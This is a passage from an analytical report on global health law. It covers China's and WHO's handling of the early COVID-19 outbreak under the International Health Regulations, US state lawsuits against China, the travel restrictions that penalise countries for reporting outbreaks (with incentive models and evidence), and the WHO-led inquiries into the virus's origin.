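| 22–23 January | WHO's Emergency Committee splits; Wuhan locks down |
| 30 January | WHO declares a PHEIC |
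| 11 March | WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic |

WHO learned of the outbreak in three ways on 31 December. Its open-source monitoring system picked up a ProMED post containing a machine translation of a Chinese news report about one of the leaked notices. WHO's office in China saw the Wuhan commission's bulletin. Taiwan's disease control agency, which had also seen the news, e-mailed WHO to ask for more information.

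None of the three was a notification from the Chinese government, though many accounts imply that there was one. *Comparing the Scope and Efficacy of COVID-19 Response Strategies in 16 Countries* states that the Chinese authorities informed WHO on 31 December, and WHO itself tweeted on 4 January that China "has reported" the cluster. WHO's later timeline is more exact, stating that WHO staff found the statement on the commission's website.

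### The notification test on 31 December

Two "yes" answers on the decision instrument were enough to oblige China to notify WHO. The event was clearly unusual, because there were 27 cases of pneumonia with no known cause. Its impact was also arguably serious. WHO had heard of no deaths, but at least one patient had not responded to the usual treatment, and failed treatment counts towards a "yes" under the annex.

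There were also signs that the disease might spread. Doctors had treated a woman who had visited the Huanan seafood market, where many of the patients had been. Her husband and son had not been there, yet their chest scans soon showed the same pattern. After SARS, other governments were likely to restrict travel in response to a new pneumonia from China, and by 1 January Taiwan and Hong Kong had announced that they would screen arriving travellers.

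Officials often disagree about how to apply the instrument, but this case was not borderline, and by 31 December China very probably had a duty to notify.

### Did China break Articles 6, 7 and 10?

Article 6 gave Beijing 72 hours to assess the event and notify WHO. The National Health Commission briefed WHO's country office on 3 January. If Beijing first received an urgent report on 30 December, its deadline was 2 January at the latest, and China was about a day late. If it first heard on 31 December, its deadline was 3 January, and China was just on time.

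Critics can answer that the briefing was not a notification, because China was replying to WHO's questions and Article 6 requires a state to report without being asked. They can also point out that a district office knew of the cases on 27 December, before the deadline began, and that Annex 1 requires local officials to pass such reports up immediately. China's defenders can fairly reply, about the first few days, that WHO already knew of the cluster and a separate notification would have given it no new information.

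China's compliance with the second part of Article 6 is harder to defend. After notifying, a state must keep sending WHO timely, accurate and sufficiently detailed information, including laboratory results. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had almost the whole genome on 2 January, but WHO received a sequence only on 11 January, the day that Zhang Yongzhen's team at Fudan University published one.

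China's defenders can argue that the article didn't require sharing genetic sequences, since it doesn't mention them. *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)* (Phelan and Gostin, 2025) lists access to sequence data among the subjects missing even from the 2024 amendments. Scientists also need time to check a result, and publishing the genome less than two weeks after the first public notice was fast. But the finding that patients had a new coronavirus was a laboratory result on any reading of the article, and WHO could not report it until 9 January.

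The most serious charge concerns human-to-human transmission. The Independent Panel thinks there were signs by the end of December that it was likely. Around 11 January, Wang Guangfa, an expert sent from Beijing, called the spread "controlled", and Wuhan's health commission said there was no evidence of human-to-human transmission. Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, entered hospital with symptoms on 12 January. The government confirmed human-to-human transmission on 20 January.

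Whether this broke Article 6 depends on what officials knew. If they knew that health workers were catching the virus and kept this from WHO, the information they gave was inaccurate and China was in breach. If they missed the infections through poor epidemiology, that is harder to call a violation. This innocent explanation is less convincing because police had reprimanded Li on 3 January for allegedly false statements about the outbreak, which would have discouraged other doctors from correcting the official account.

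Article 7 requires a state to share all relevant public health information once it has evidence of an unusual event, so officials cannot justify withholding it by saying they were still completing their assessment. But the article sets no deadline, and a state's defenders can argue that "all relevant" information does not include every unconfirmed finding.

Another question is whose knowledge counts as the state's. Under the general law of state responsibility, a city government's conduct is the state's conduct, so China cannot easily avoid responsibility by blaming Wuhan's government. A private laboratory's knowledge does not count as the state's until the laboratory tells an official. The same gap would exist if an AI company knew of an incident before its government did.

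By the Panel's chronology, China met the 24-hour deadline in Article 10, because WHO made the formal request on 3 January and the briefing took place the same day. WHO had first asked for information on 1 January, and if that request counts, China was about a day late. Lawrence dates the process to 31 December, when WHO headquarters told its China office to request verification, but China's deadline does not run from an instruction to WHO's own staff.

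The content of China's 3 January statement is harder to defend than its timing. According to WHO, officials described a "viral pneumonia of unknown cause" a day after a state laboratory sequenced nearly all of the virus. The officials may not have known about the sequence, or may have doubted it. If they knew, they left out information that Article 10 required them to give.

No court or tribunal has ruled on any of this. The Independent Panel said it did not intend to assign blame, so the fact that it reported no breach does not mean it found that China complied. The published record better supports a charge that China gave incomplete information than a charge that it missed deadlines, but proving even the first charge would require internal Chinese documents.

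### WHO's caution in January

WHO depended on China for information but chose how to present it. At a press briefing on 14 January, it said that limited human-to-human transmission was "certainly possible". The same day, it tweeted that Chinese investigators had found "no clear evidence" of human-to-human transmission. Both statements were accurate, but a busy health minister could easily have taken the tweet as reassurance.

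WHO's Western Pacific office reported evidence of limited spread between people on 19 January, one day before China's announcement. Chinese authorities agreed on 15 January to a WHO visit, and the first mission reached Wuhan on 20 January.

The Panel credits WHO with alerting countries quickly and telling health workers how to protect themselves. It criticizes WHO for waiting for evidence of transmission between people when it could have advised governments to assume it. The Panel would apply that presumption to any new respiratory pathogen until evidence showed otherwise. This would produce false alarms, since some animal viruses infect people but don't spread between them. The presumption imposes little burden if it only leads to masks in hospitals and closer contact tracing, but it would be much more disruptive if governments used it to justify closing borders.

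The 15 members of the Emergency Committee then split evenly on 23 January over whether to recommend a PHEIC. Several thought they had too little information for a yes-or-no decision. Tedros accepted the outcome and did not declare an emergency. Wuhan locked down that day, with 830 reported cases according to the Independent Panel's main report and 581 according to its companion volume, *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021).

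The Panel thinks the outbreak probably met the criteria by 22 January. Patel and George go further in *Updating the International Health Regulations*, calling it widely accepted that the declaration on 30 January came late and that valuable time was lost. But the declaration came eight days after the committee's first meeting, and what governments did next makes it doubtful that the delay made much difference.

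### February 2020

When WHO declared the emergency, it knew of 98 cases and no deaths in 18 countries outside China. The virus had spread from person to person in four of those countries. The committee said it was "still possible to interrupt virus spread" if countries detected cases early, isolated patients and traced their contacts. On 4 February, when there were 176 cases outside China, Tedros told governments they had "a window of opportunity".

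Most governments did little until March, and the Panel calls February 2020 "a lost month". By 11 March, when WHO called the outbreak a pandemic, there were 118,000 reported cases in 114 countries. Earlier low case numbers had been misleading because many countries tested only people who had symptoms and had recently travelled from Wuhan, so they could not detect local spread.

According to the Panel, governments failed to act because they did not grasp the threat or know how to respond to it, and because waiting seemed less burdensome than acting while the danger was uncertain. The follow-up report *No Time to Gamble* (Clark and Johnson Sirleaf, 2024) adds that many officials took "PHEIC" for a bureaucratic acronym rather than a call to action. Phelan and Gostin think WHO's delay in using the word "pandemic" also held governments back, though they note that the Regulations then gave WHO no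 power to declare a pandemic.

The Panel studied 28 countries and found that those that recognised the threat early and responded comprehensively fared much better. Its examples of aggressive containment include New Zealand, South Korea, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam. Several Asian governments had built clear chains of command after SARS. The governments that acted early had the same warning from WHO as everyone else, which suggests that the warning contained enough information to act on.

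Governments that did little in February 2020 mostly broke no law. WHO's recommendations were not binding, and nothing in the Regulations obliged a government to start testing or buy masks on 31 January. China's critics, by contrast, can name specific articles that it may have broken.

### Did the rules fail, or the people applying them?

The Independent Panel blamed much of the delay in January 2020 on the rules. Its summary praises the clinicians in Wuhan for spotting the cluster quickly but calls the procedures for notification and declaration "much too slow". Its main report describes the IHR as "a conservative instrument" that holds back rapid action, because WHO has to verify reports, respect confidentiality and wait for a threshold to be met, while news of an outbreak spreads online within hours. The companion volume adds that some duties to share information are "too vague".

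For February the Panel blamed conduct. It found that the worst-performing countries had devalued science, denied the danger and delayed.

The IHR Review Committee also reported in May 2021, and it put more weight on how states had behaved. It said that states' failure to comply with some of their obligations, particularly on preparedness, had helped turn COVID-19 into a prolonged emergency, and it recommended that states regularly review one another's compliance. According to Phelan and Gostin, the reviews that followed the H1N1 pandemic and the West African Ebola epidemic had also stressed compliance over new content in the regulations.

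The Panel's case against the rules is convincing on the PHEIC, because the committee might well have used an intermediate level of alarm on 23 January if one had existed. It is less convincing on WHO's messages. No article prevented WHO from telling governments to assume that the virus was spreading between people, and in 2003, under weaker rules, it issued much stronger warnings about SARS. Faster procedures would not have helped much either if Chinese officials had still said there was no evidence of transmission. The rules' vagueness is still a defect, because it lets a government share information selectively and claim to have complied.

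### What earlier action might have saved

In a 2020 paper in *Nature*, Shengjie Lai of the University of Southampton and his colleagues modelled how the virus had spread between Chinese cities, using mobile phone location data to track travel. They then ran the model again with China's restrictions starting sooner. They estimated that starting one week earlier would have cut the number of cases in China by 66% by the end of February, two weeks earlier by 86%, and three weeks earlier by 95%.

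These figures measure the value of an earlier lockdown, though people sometimes treat them as the harm done by China's late reporting. On 2 January, three weeks before the Wuhan lockdown, officials were about to brief WHO on 44 cases of pneumonia. It is hard to imagine any government confining a city of millions over so few cases, however honest its reports. The model also covers only mainland China. Estimating how much an earlier report to WHO would have helped other countries requires guessing how their governments would have used the extra time, and their response in February gives little reason to expect they would have used it well.

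If the authorities had confirmed human-to-human spread a week or two earlier, hospitals could have protected their staff sooner, and some travellers would probably have stayed at home. The Panel notes that Wuhan had few restrictions on movement before 23 January and that people were travelling widely within China and abroad.

### Why no state used Article 56

Under Article 56, states that cannot settle a dispute by negotiation or mediation may agree to refer it to WHO's Director-General. Arbitration is compulsory only between states that have both accepted it in advance, so a case against China would have needed China's consent, which it was unlikely to give.

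Even with consent, a claimant would have had to show that an earlier or fuller report would have changed the outcome. China's lawyers would have asked what the claimant did in the six weeks after WHO declared an emergency. A state that had closed its borders against WHO's advice might also have faced a counterclaim. The next outbreak could start anywhere, so any government that won damages would have helped to create a precedent that could be used against it. These are inferences, because governments rarely explain why they do not sue, but each would be a sensible reason to avoid arbitration.

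Article 75 of the WHO Constitution offers another route, referring unsettled disputes about the Constitution to the International Court of Justice. A state would have had to argue that late reporting violated the Constitution itself, and none tried this either.

### Missouri's judgment and the attempt to collect it

Plaintiffs in the United States have filed almost 30 suits in American courts against China and Chinese bodies since 2020, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *New Developments in U.S. Covid Litigation Against China* (2025). The main obstacle is the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, which protects foreign governments from most suits in those courts.

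Missouri sued China in 2020, and a federal judge at first dismissed the case on grounds of sovereign immunity. A divided appeals court revived one claim, that China had hoarded masks and other protective equipment, because the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act makes an exception for commercial activity. China called the suit "absurd" and did not take part. In March 2025 the judge entered a default judgment of more than $24 billion. Missouri's expert had estimated past and future losses of over $8 billion in state tax revenue between 2020 and 2051, and the judge tripled that figure, as antitrust law allows.

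Dodge's *The $24 Billion Judgment Against China in Missouri’s COVID Suit* explains that immunity barred most of Missouri's claims and that the judgment concerns the hoarding of equipment. The court did not decide whether China had notified WHO on time. The Missouri Attorney General's *Attorney General Andrew Bailey Secures Historic $24 Billion Judgment Against China* is therefore misleading when it describes the ruling as a judgment against China "for unleashing the COVID-19 pandemic".

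Mississippi won a similar default judgment in November 2025, for more than $25 billion. Most of it appears to come from a penalty of $1,000 for each of about 20.8 million hoarded items, including single gloves. The Transnational Litigation Blog points out that the penalty per item is twice the penalty per death that the judge applied under another Mississippi law, and that the immunities act forbids punitive damages against a foreign state.

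Neither state is likely to collect much. AP's *Missouri seeks federal help in pressing China for $25 billion in COVID damages* (2025) reports that Missouri asked the US State Department in November 2025 to formally deliver its judgment to China, a required step before any seizure. Missouri also said it would pursue assets fully or partly owned by the Chinese government. But the law allows the seizure of a foreign government's property only if that government used the property for the commercial activity behind the claim. Missouri would therefore have to find Chinese state assets in the United States that were used in hoarding masks. Farmland, Treasury bonds and the property of separate Chinese companies would not qualify. One expert quoted in Insurance Journal's *Missouri Threatens to Seize Chinese Assets Across US in $24 Billion Lawsuit* (2025) doubted that Missouri would succeed.

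Fortune (2025) reported in December that China had responded with its own lawsuit, seeking the equivalent of $50.5 billion plus legal fees. Missouri's attorney general, Catherine Hanaway, called the suit "a stalling tactic".

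## Travel and trade restrictions that punish reporting

Governments that report an outbreak promptly can lose trade and visitors within days, whereas no court has penalised China for the way it reported COVID-19. When Peru reported cholera in 1991, its South American neighbours immediately banned Peruvian food. *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2007) puts Peru's losses in food sales and tourism at $790 million, far more than the epidemic cost the country in illness and lost work.

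### What Article 43 allows

The IHR call such restrictions additional health measures. Article 43 permits them if they have a scientific basis and no reasonable alternative would protect health well enough with less disruption to traffic or less intrusion on travellers.

When scientific evidence of a risk is insufficient, a government may rely on "available information", including information from WHO and other international bodies. The evidence is nearly always insufficient in the first days of a new disease, so it is hard to show that an early ban broke the rules.

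A state that imposes a ban has 48 hours from its start to give WHO the health reasons, so WHO may first hear of the ban after it has begun. The state does not need WHO's approval. WHO passes the reasons on to other states. A country harmed by the ban can request consultations and, under the 2024 amendments that WHO circulated, can hold them through the Director-General. The talks stay confidential unless the parties agree otherwise, so a small exporting country cannot easily use them to embarrass a large customer.

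Many states do not even give their reasons for restricting travel. When WHO declared COVID-19 an emergency on 30 January 2020, it advised against restricting travel or trade. In its situation report of 7 February, WHO counted 72 states with travel restrictions, of which only 23 (32%) had reported them to WHO. The true compliance rate was probably lower, since the count does not show how many of the 23 reported within the 48-hour limit.

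### From Ebola in 2014 to Ebola in 2026

During the West African Ebola epidemic, WHO advised against general travel bans. It recommended restricting travel only for people who had or might have the disease, and for their contacts. The Emergency Committee repeated this advice in September 2014, according to HCPLive's *WHO Announces Update on Ebola Outbreak*.

Rhymer and Speare (2016), in *Countries’ response to WHO’s travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak*, checked how many governments followed this advice. They searched official, travel and news websites in March and April 2015 and wrote to embassies when the websites were unclear. Of the 187 states with usable information, 43 refused entry to foreigners who had recently been in a country with widespread transmission. Another 15 imposed other substantial restrictions, mostly quarantine or a medical certificate, bringing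 the total to 31% of the states.

Entry bans were most common in the Americas (15 of 35 countries) and Africa (18 of 44). Only one of 53 European countries imposed a ban. Australia stopped processing visas for people from the affected countries but said this was not a travel ban. The eight states that demanded a certificate gained little from it, because symptoms can take 21 days to appear and an infected person may test negative until the third day of illness.

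These 58 states went further than WHO advised, but a state broke the law only if its measure failed the tests in Article 43. The certificates probably failed, but a quarantine might have passed. The count depends on timing and definitions. At one of its meetings during the epidemic, WHO's committee counted 34 countries with disproportionate measures, according to Infection Control Today's *WHO Committee Says Ebola Remains Public Health Emergency*.

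*Learning from Ebola Virus* claims that Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone sent WHO falsely low case numbers for months to avoid restrictions. The motive is plausible, but weak surveillance would also have produced low numbers. The three countries lost an estimated $2.2 billion of output in 2015, according to *Pacing Forward in the Face of Fragility*. That figure combines the effects of the disease, public fear and the restrictions, so it does not show what the restrictions alone cost.

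The omicron variant of COVID-19 is a clearer case, because South Africa reported it quickly and suffered for doing so. It told WHO on 24 November 2021, and within about two days Britain suspended flights from six southern African countries. From 29 November the United States barred most foreigners who had recently been in any of eight countries in the region. Several of the countries affected had not yet found a case. South Africa's foreign ministry said the restrictions amounted to punishing the country for its advanced genetic sequencing, and its scientists warned that cancelled flights would delay the laboratory supplies they needed to track the variant. Dutch authorities then found omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa's report. Britain lifted its restrictions in mid-December and the United States on 31 December, when omicron was already spreading widely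 in both countries.

Governments reacted in much the same way to the Bundibugyo emergency in 2026. In May the United States barred foreigners who had been in Congo, Uganda or South Sudan within the previous 21 days. It later extended the 30-day order to permanent residents, according to IBTimes UK's *Rare Ebola Strain Border Panic Triggers Swift US Travel Bans*. Tasamba (2026) reports in *World Health Organization chief warns countries against travel restrictions due to Ebola* that Canada restricted residents of the same three countries and that Rwanda refused entry to foreigners who had passed through Congo in the last 30 days. WHO's declaration had named Congo and Uganda as the affected countries, but not South Sudan.

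In Kampala in June, Tedros called the restrictions on Uganda unnecessary because the country had reported openly, according to allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026). Uganda called the limits on air travel unfair when it had 19 confirmed cases and two deaths, New Vision's *Health* (2026) reports. But Uganda had also limited travel from Congo. In October, after a woman who had travelled from Uganda tested positive in Nigeria, Uganda barred transit passengers who had been in Congo, allAfrica reported. It also made its citizens returning from Congo pay for 21 days of quarantine, according to ABC News' *Uganda tightens Ebola border controls* (2026).

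By November the United States was refusing boarding to anyone who had been in Congo within 21 days, including American citizens. The rule applied even to passengers whose plane had only stopped at a Congolese airport, according to The Standard's *US tightens Ebola travel rules, pours millions Into African response*. That month Tedros told the Emergency Committee that such measures discourage countries from reporting outbreaks quickly (ABC Color, *El comité de emergencia de la OMS se reúne*, 2026).

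### When reporting pays

A simple model shows when Tedros's warning should hold. Let C be the cost of the restrictions that follow a report, and A the value of the aid a country gains by reporting. Let p be the chance that someone exposes a government that stays silent, and D the extra penalty it then faces for concealment.

A government that reports gets A − C. A silent government loses nothing if nobody finds out. If someone does, it suffers the restrictions anyway, plus the penalty, so on average silence is worth −p(C + D). Reporting is the better choice when

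A + pD > (1 − p)C

which is the same as p > (C − A)/(C + D).

Suppose, for illustration, that C is 100, A is 10 and D is 50. Reporting is then the better choice only if the chance of exposure exceeds 90/150, or 0.6. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

| Case | Reporting pays if p exceeds |
|---|---|
| C = 100, A = 10, D = 50 | 0.60 |
| No penalty for concealment (D = 0) | 0.90 |
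| Penalty doubles (D = 100) | 0.45 |
| Aid rises to 40 | 0.40 |
| Restrictions cost half as much (C = 50) | 0.40 |

Penalties work badly when exposure is unlikely. If the probability of exposure, p, is only 0.1, the penalty, D, would have to exceed 800, eight times the cost of the restrictions. The IHR contain no penalty. Aid avoids this weakness because a country that reports is certain to receive it. Monitoring news and rumours also helps, because it makes exposure more likely. An AI developer deciding whether to disclose an incident might face a similar choice.

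The model leaves out the people who may die because help came late, the chance that an outbreak will fade by itself before anyone notices, and the government's sense of legal duty and its reputation in later outbreaks. It also treats the government as one decision-maker, although the first person to keep quiet may be a provincial official who fears for his job and will receive none of the aid. A minister may also prefer a larger loss after an election to a smaller one before it.

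### Two published models and a test

Malani, a law professor, and Laxminarayan, an economist, built a fuller model. A country that detects an outbreak decides whether to tell WHO. If it does, WHO sends medical help and the country's trading partners may restrict trade. The country reports if

S ≤ (q₀ − q₁)L

where S is the cost of the restrictions, q₀ and q₁ are the chances that the outbreak becomes an epidemic without and with WHO's help, and L is the loss of life at home in an epidemic.

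In Malani and Laxminarayan's model, the value of aid comes from the epidemic it may prevent, while the simpler model just assumes that aid has value. In the basic version of their model, nobody exposes a silent government in time. Nobody punishes it later either, because Malani and Laxminarayan think other states would find it politically unpalatable to punish a country that is already suffering. Setting p to zero in the simpler model gives the same rule, that a government reports if aid is worth more than the restrictions cost. The basic version therefore leaves out cases like SARS, where outsiders exposed the concealment while the epidemic was still growing.

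The model also explains why restrictions tend to be too harsh. Lost trade hurts both sides, but trading partners consider only their own losses, so they restrict trade more than they would if they also had to consider the reporting country's losses. WHO cannot offset this by threatening to withhold help, because WHO would want to send help anyway once an outbreak had begun.

*Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2011) concludes that restrictions on countries that have reported nothing can encourage reporting, since a country that is already losing trade has less left to lose. South Sudan was in roughly this position in May 2026. In the illustrative example, if a country that has reported nothing already bears restrictions costing 40, the chance of exposure needed to make reporting worthwhile falls from 0.6 to about 0.45. But this effect is a poor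 reason to restrict such countries, because most of them may have no outbreak to report.

The other conclusion is that better tests may not increase reporting. When a positive result is more reliable, trading partners respond to it more strongly, so a country loses more by reporting it honestly. South Africa's experience with omicron fits this, although one case cannot confirm a general result.

*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) tested whether governments respond to such incentives, using meningitis reports from 54 African countries. Two changes made the test possible. In 1988, after an outbreak during the Hajj, Saudi Arabia began requiring pilgrims to be vaccinated, and countries that reported meningitis risked closer scrutiny of their citizens. The vaccine cost $55, too much for many travellers. In 1996, an international group began supplying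 subsidised vaccine to countries that could show their case numbers had passed an epidemic threshold.

Compared with the earlier trend, about 5% of countries a year stopped reporting any meningitis cases under the Hajj rule, and about 6% a year started again once reporting brought them vaccine. Reports of measles, which neither change affected, showed no similar shifts. Reporting fell most outside the "meningitis belt", the 21 countries with a history of large outbreaks. Countries in the belt could hardly claim to have no cases, so they had less to gain by not reporting.

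This is the best evidence that both restrictions and aid affect reporting, but it has limits. The vaccine programme also introduced a standard method of reporting, which would have raised the number of reported cases by itself. Laxminarayan and colleagues reply that better methods should have raised reporting most inside the belt, where the rise was smaller. The fall under the Hajj rule was also less statistically certain when they compared it with measles. The data are yearly case counts from before the present Regulations, so they cannot show whether a government today would delay a 24-hour notification.

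### Do travel bans work?

Travel restrictions can help, which makes it harder for states to agree to stop using them. A ban usually delays an epidemic rather than preventing it, because it blocks only a share of infected travellers while their number keeps growing. Suppose the number of infected people trying to travel doubles every five days. If a ban stops 90% of them, then after a little over three doublings, or about 17 days, as many infected people arrive each day as did just before the ban. If it stops 99%, reaching that point takes about 33 days.

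Modelling studies of real outbreaks mostly find delays of this kind. Chiara Poletto and colleagues estimated in *Eurosurveillance* in 2014 that reduced air traffic during the West African Ebola epidemic delayed its spread to new countries by only a few weeks. In *Science* in 2020, Matteo Chinazzi and colleagues estimated that closing off Wuhan delayed the epidemic elsewhere in mainland China by three to five days, but cut cases exported to other countries by nearly 80% until mid-February. They also found that cutting travel to and from China by 90% would do little unless countries reduced transmission at home by half or more.

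A travel ban can also help a country with almost no infections a great deal, but it does very little for one that already has a large epidemic. In a 2021 paper in *The Lancet Public Health*, Timothy Russell and colleagues estimated that, at normal levels of travel, imported cases would have made up more than 10% of new infections in 102 of 136 countries in May 2020. By September they would have made up no more than 10% in 106 of 162 countries, because local spread had grown.

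This is why island states are at the centre of the dispute. New Zealand closed its border to most foreigners on 19 March 2020 and eliminated local transmission within a few months. Tonga and Kiribati kept COVID-19 out of their communities until early 2022, and even this temporary delay was valuable because it gave many people time to be vaccinated before the virus arrived. In the 1918 influenza pandemic, American Samoa kept ships under strict quarantine and recorded no deaths, while neighbouring Western Samoa let in an infected ship and lost about a fifth of its people.

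These places also had the advantage of few entry points and little traffic, and New Zealand imposed a severe lockdown and quarantined returning citizens. Britain is an island too, but it had a large epidemic, partly because many infected travellers had arrived before it acted. Iceland relied heavily on border testing and kept deaths low without a complete closure. Such comparisons cannot separate the effect of border restrictions from that of a government's other measures. Even so, the record of the small Pacific states is very hard to explain without their closed borders, which is enough to reject the claim that travel restrictions never work.

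WHO's own advice had moved partway towards this view by 29 February 2020. WHO still said that bans were usually ineffective at keeping cases out, but accepted that restrictions might be justified at the start of an outbreak to gain time. Many governments had restricted travel from China by then, but the Independent Panel found that they did little with the weeks they gained.

A flat ban on restrictions would therefore require some governments to give up a measure that may save many of their citizens. Tonga would have had good reason to opt out of such a rule or break it, and larger countries could have pointed to Tonga when they did the same. A general promise not to punish reporting would also be hardest to keep during an outbreak, when it mattered most. Every state gains from the promise beforehand, but once a neighbour has reported an outbreak, each state is better off closing its own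 border and hoping that the others keep theirs open. Governments had already imposed restrictions beyond the fixed limits in the 1969 regulations.

Even a ban on official measures would not prevent all the economic harm of reporting. Airlines decided on their own to stop flying to the West African countries with Ebola, and the committee noted that several had still not resumed flights. Tourists can also stay away without a government order.

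### Paying countries that report

In the model, compensating a country for part of its loss has the same effect as giving it more aid. With the illustrative figures and a 0.3 chance of exposure, a country would need more than 55 in aid and compensation combined to make reporting worthwhile. It already receives 10 in aid, so compensation would have to cover a little under half of what the restrictions cost it.

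The IHR do not compensate states for the exports and tourism they lose by reporting an outbreak. The financing mechanism in Article 44 bis instead helps states find money for core capacities and can attract voluntary contributions. *Equity and Pandemic Preparedness* points out that the 2024 amendments placed no concrete duty on rich countries to provide financial support.

Compensation already works this way in farming, where many governments pay farmers for poultry they have to kill because of bird flu, partly so that farmers will report sick birds. Those losses are easy to calculate because officials can count the dead birds and look up the price. It would be harder to work out how much of Peru's $790 million loss came from import bans and how much from tourists who were afraid of cholera. Every country also benefits from an early warning whether or not it contributes to a fund, so each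 has a reason to let others pay. Generous payments might also weaken the incentive to prevent outbreaks, though a fund could reduce that problem by paying only part of the loss and only to governments that notified on time.

Fast finance is more modest and has better evidence behind it. The meningitis programme gave countries something they needed during the outbreak, and reporting rose. The timing matters as much as the amount, as the World Bank found with its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, launched in 2017 and partly funded by catastrophe bonds. The facility's insurance paid out only after a disease had killed a set number of people and spread across borders. The insurance paid nothing for Congo's Ebola outbreak of 2018–2020, and its COVID-19 payment of about $196 million came in April 2020, when no government needed an incentive to report the disease. WHO's emergency fund can release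 up to $500,000 within 24 hours, but that is a tiny fraction of what Peru lost.

The same government can also provide aid and impose restrictions. The United States pledged $375 million to the joint African response plan in 2026 while refusing passengers from Congo. The Congolese government's net gain from openness depends on both the aid and the restrictions.

### Reviewing and exposing restrictions

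Reviewing restrictions sooner would reduce their cost, C. In the example, halving C lowers the required chance of exposure from 0.6 to 0.4. Article 43 gives states three months to review a measure. The British and American omicron bans ended well before then, so the duty to review never applied to them, but they had already done much of their damage to the southern African tourist season. A review after two weeks would have come when there was good evidence that omicron was spreading elsewhere.

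Reviewing a restriction doesn't always lead to loosening it. The American order of May 2026 was to last 30 days while officials assessed the risk, but by November the restrictions on travellers from Congo were stricter. That may have been reasonable, since the epidemic there had grown enormously. To be useful, a review would have to establish whether the measure still does enough good to justify the harm it causes, and someone outside the government that imposed it should be able to see the findings.

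Public naming is the easiest remedy and probably the weakest by itself. WHO has said that peer pressure and public knowledge are the best incentives to follow its advice, but Rhymer and Speare found no clear negative consequences for states that ignored it. When 58 governments impose restrictions beyond WHO's advice, none of them stands out. Voters may also reward a leader who closes the border, in which case WHO's criticism does that leader no political harm. Tedros did not name the governments concerned when he appealed in Bunia to "countries that have imposed travel bans or border closures", as quoted in Ada Derana's *WHO urges countries to reconsider travel restrictions amid Ebola outbreak* (2026).

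Article 43 requires WHO to share governments' reasons for their restrictions with other States Parties, but not to publish them. WHO could make better use of these reasons by publishing them. An airline, an opposition party or a national court could then compare a government's reason with the evidence, or see that it had given none. In February 2020, WHO already had enough information to list the 49 states that had restricted travel without reporting it.

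## Investigating where an outbreak came from

The IHR require a government to report an outbreak and share what it knows about the source, but they give nobody the right to enter the country and establish the cause. Other treaties help little. The UN Secretary-General can investigate the alleged use of biological weapons, but not an ordinary laboratory accident. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention can ask one another for consultations under Article V but cannot compel useful answers. On 29 December 2020, US State Department officials circulated a draft cable asking China for such consultations, according to emails described in Rational Ground's *A Paper Trail of Trying to Look Under Rocks*.

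The gap partly reflects the Regulations' purpose. Phelan and Gostin note that the 2005 text focused on containing the spread of disease and did little to prevent outbreaks at their source, such as when a virus passes from animals to people. Prevention is the main practical reason to investigate an outbreak's origin.

### Source, fault and payment

People arguing about the origin of COVID-19 often conflate what the source was, whether anyone was at fault, and who should pay. The source is a matter of fact, such as which animal or laboratory sample infected the first patient. Fault depends on what people did and what they should have done. Whether anyone owes money also depends on the law.

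Where the virus came from does not determine whether anyone was at fault. Officials could be at fault for a market outbreak if they let traders sell animals illegally, while a laboratory leak may have happened even though the technician followed every rule. A state can also owe money without being at fault. The treaty on damage from space objects makes the launching state liable for harm on the ground whether or not it was careless. The Soviet Union paid Canada C$3 million after a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978. The IHR contain no comparable liability rule, and Missouri's judgment against China did not concern the source of the virus.

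A government that expects others to treat a finding about the source as an admission of fault, and then to demand compensation, has a strong reason to obstruct the inquiry, even if it does not know what investigators would find.

### The joint study of 2021

In May 2020 the World Health Assembly asked WHO to help identify the "zoonotic" (animal) source of the COVID-19 virus and how it had reached people. This wording assumed that the virus came from an animal. In July, WHO and China agreed that Chinese scientists would carry out the first studies, and that international experts would mainly review the results and work with the Chinese scientists to plan further studies. The international experts reached Wuhan in January 2021, a year after the outbreak became public.

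Their joint report with the Chinese team, published in March 2021, ranked four explanations:

| How the virus reached people | Rating |
|---|---|
| From bats through another animal | Likely to very likely |
| Directly from bats or another natural host | Possible to likely |
| On frozen food | Possible |
| Through a laboratory incident | Extremely unlikely |

The last rating rested on little evidence. Staff at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied bat coronaviruses, told the team that they followed proper procedures, but the team did not inspect the laboratories. On the day the report came out, Tedros said its assessment of a laboratory incident had not been extensive enough. He offered to send specialists to investigate further and said the team had struggled to get raw data. Peter Ben Embarek, who led the international team, later told Danish television that his Chinese counterparts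 had accepted a discussion of the laboratory hypothesis only on condition that the report recommended no specific studies of it.

In July 2021 WHO proposed a second phase that included audits of laboratories in Wuhan. China rejected the plan.

### SAGO and the records it did not get

Tedros then set up the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO), a panel of 27 experts. It had to design a method for investigating the origin of any new pathogen and apply it to COVID-19. Its preliminary report of June 2022 recommended further studies of animals, early patients and laboratories. After 52 meetings, WHO published the panel's second report, *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2*, on 27 June 2025.

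SAGO concluded that the available evidence best supports an animal origin, either directly from bats or through another species. It could not rule out a laboratory accident, because it had not received the records it needed to assess one. It found no scientific support for deliberate manipulation of the virus and no new evidence for the frozen-food explanation. Chinese researchers had tested more than 55 million samples from the frozen-food trade in 2020 and 2021 and found only 1,455 positive, but none of those samples dated from 2019.

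The group was not unanimous. Its Chinese, Russian and Cambodian members asked not to be listed as authors, and a fourth member resigned two weeks before publication. Maria Guzman, a Cuban member, remained an author but objected in a footnote to evaluating a laboratory incident at all. Twenty-three of the original members later restated the findings in *Nature* under the title *COVID’s origins*. Global Issues' *Four Years Later, Still No Clarity* (2025) reported outside criticism that the report added very little.

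SAGO had no access to original raw data from any source. It lists what WHO requested and did not receive:

- more than 500 genetic sequences from patients infected early in 2020
- details of the animals sold at Wuhan's markets and the farms that supplied them
- staff health records, biosafety documents and research records from Wuhan's laboratories
- the evidence behind American and German government assessments

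China considers its part of the work finished. In an April 2025 white paper, it again attributed the outbreak to frozen goods from abroad, and it has proposed that investigators look at laboratories in other countries. Tedros said that "all hypotheses must remain on the table" and appealed to China to share its data (WHO, 2025).

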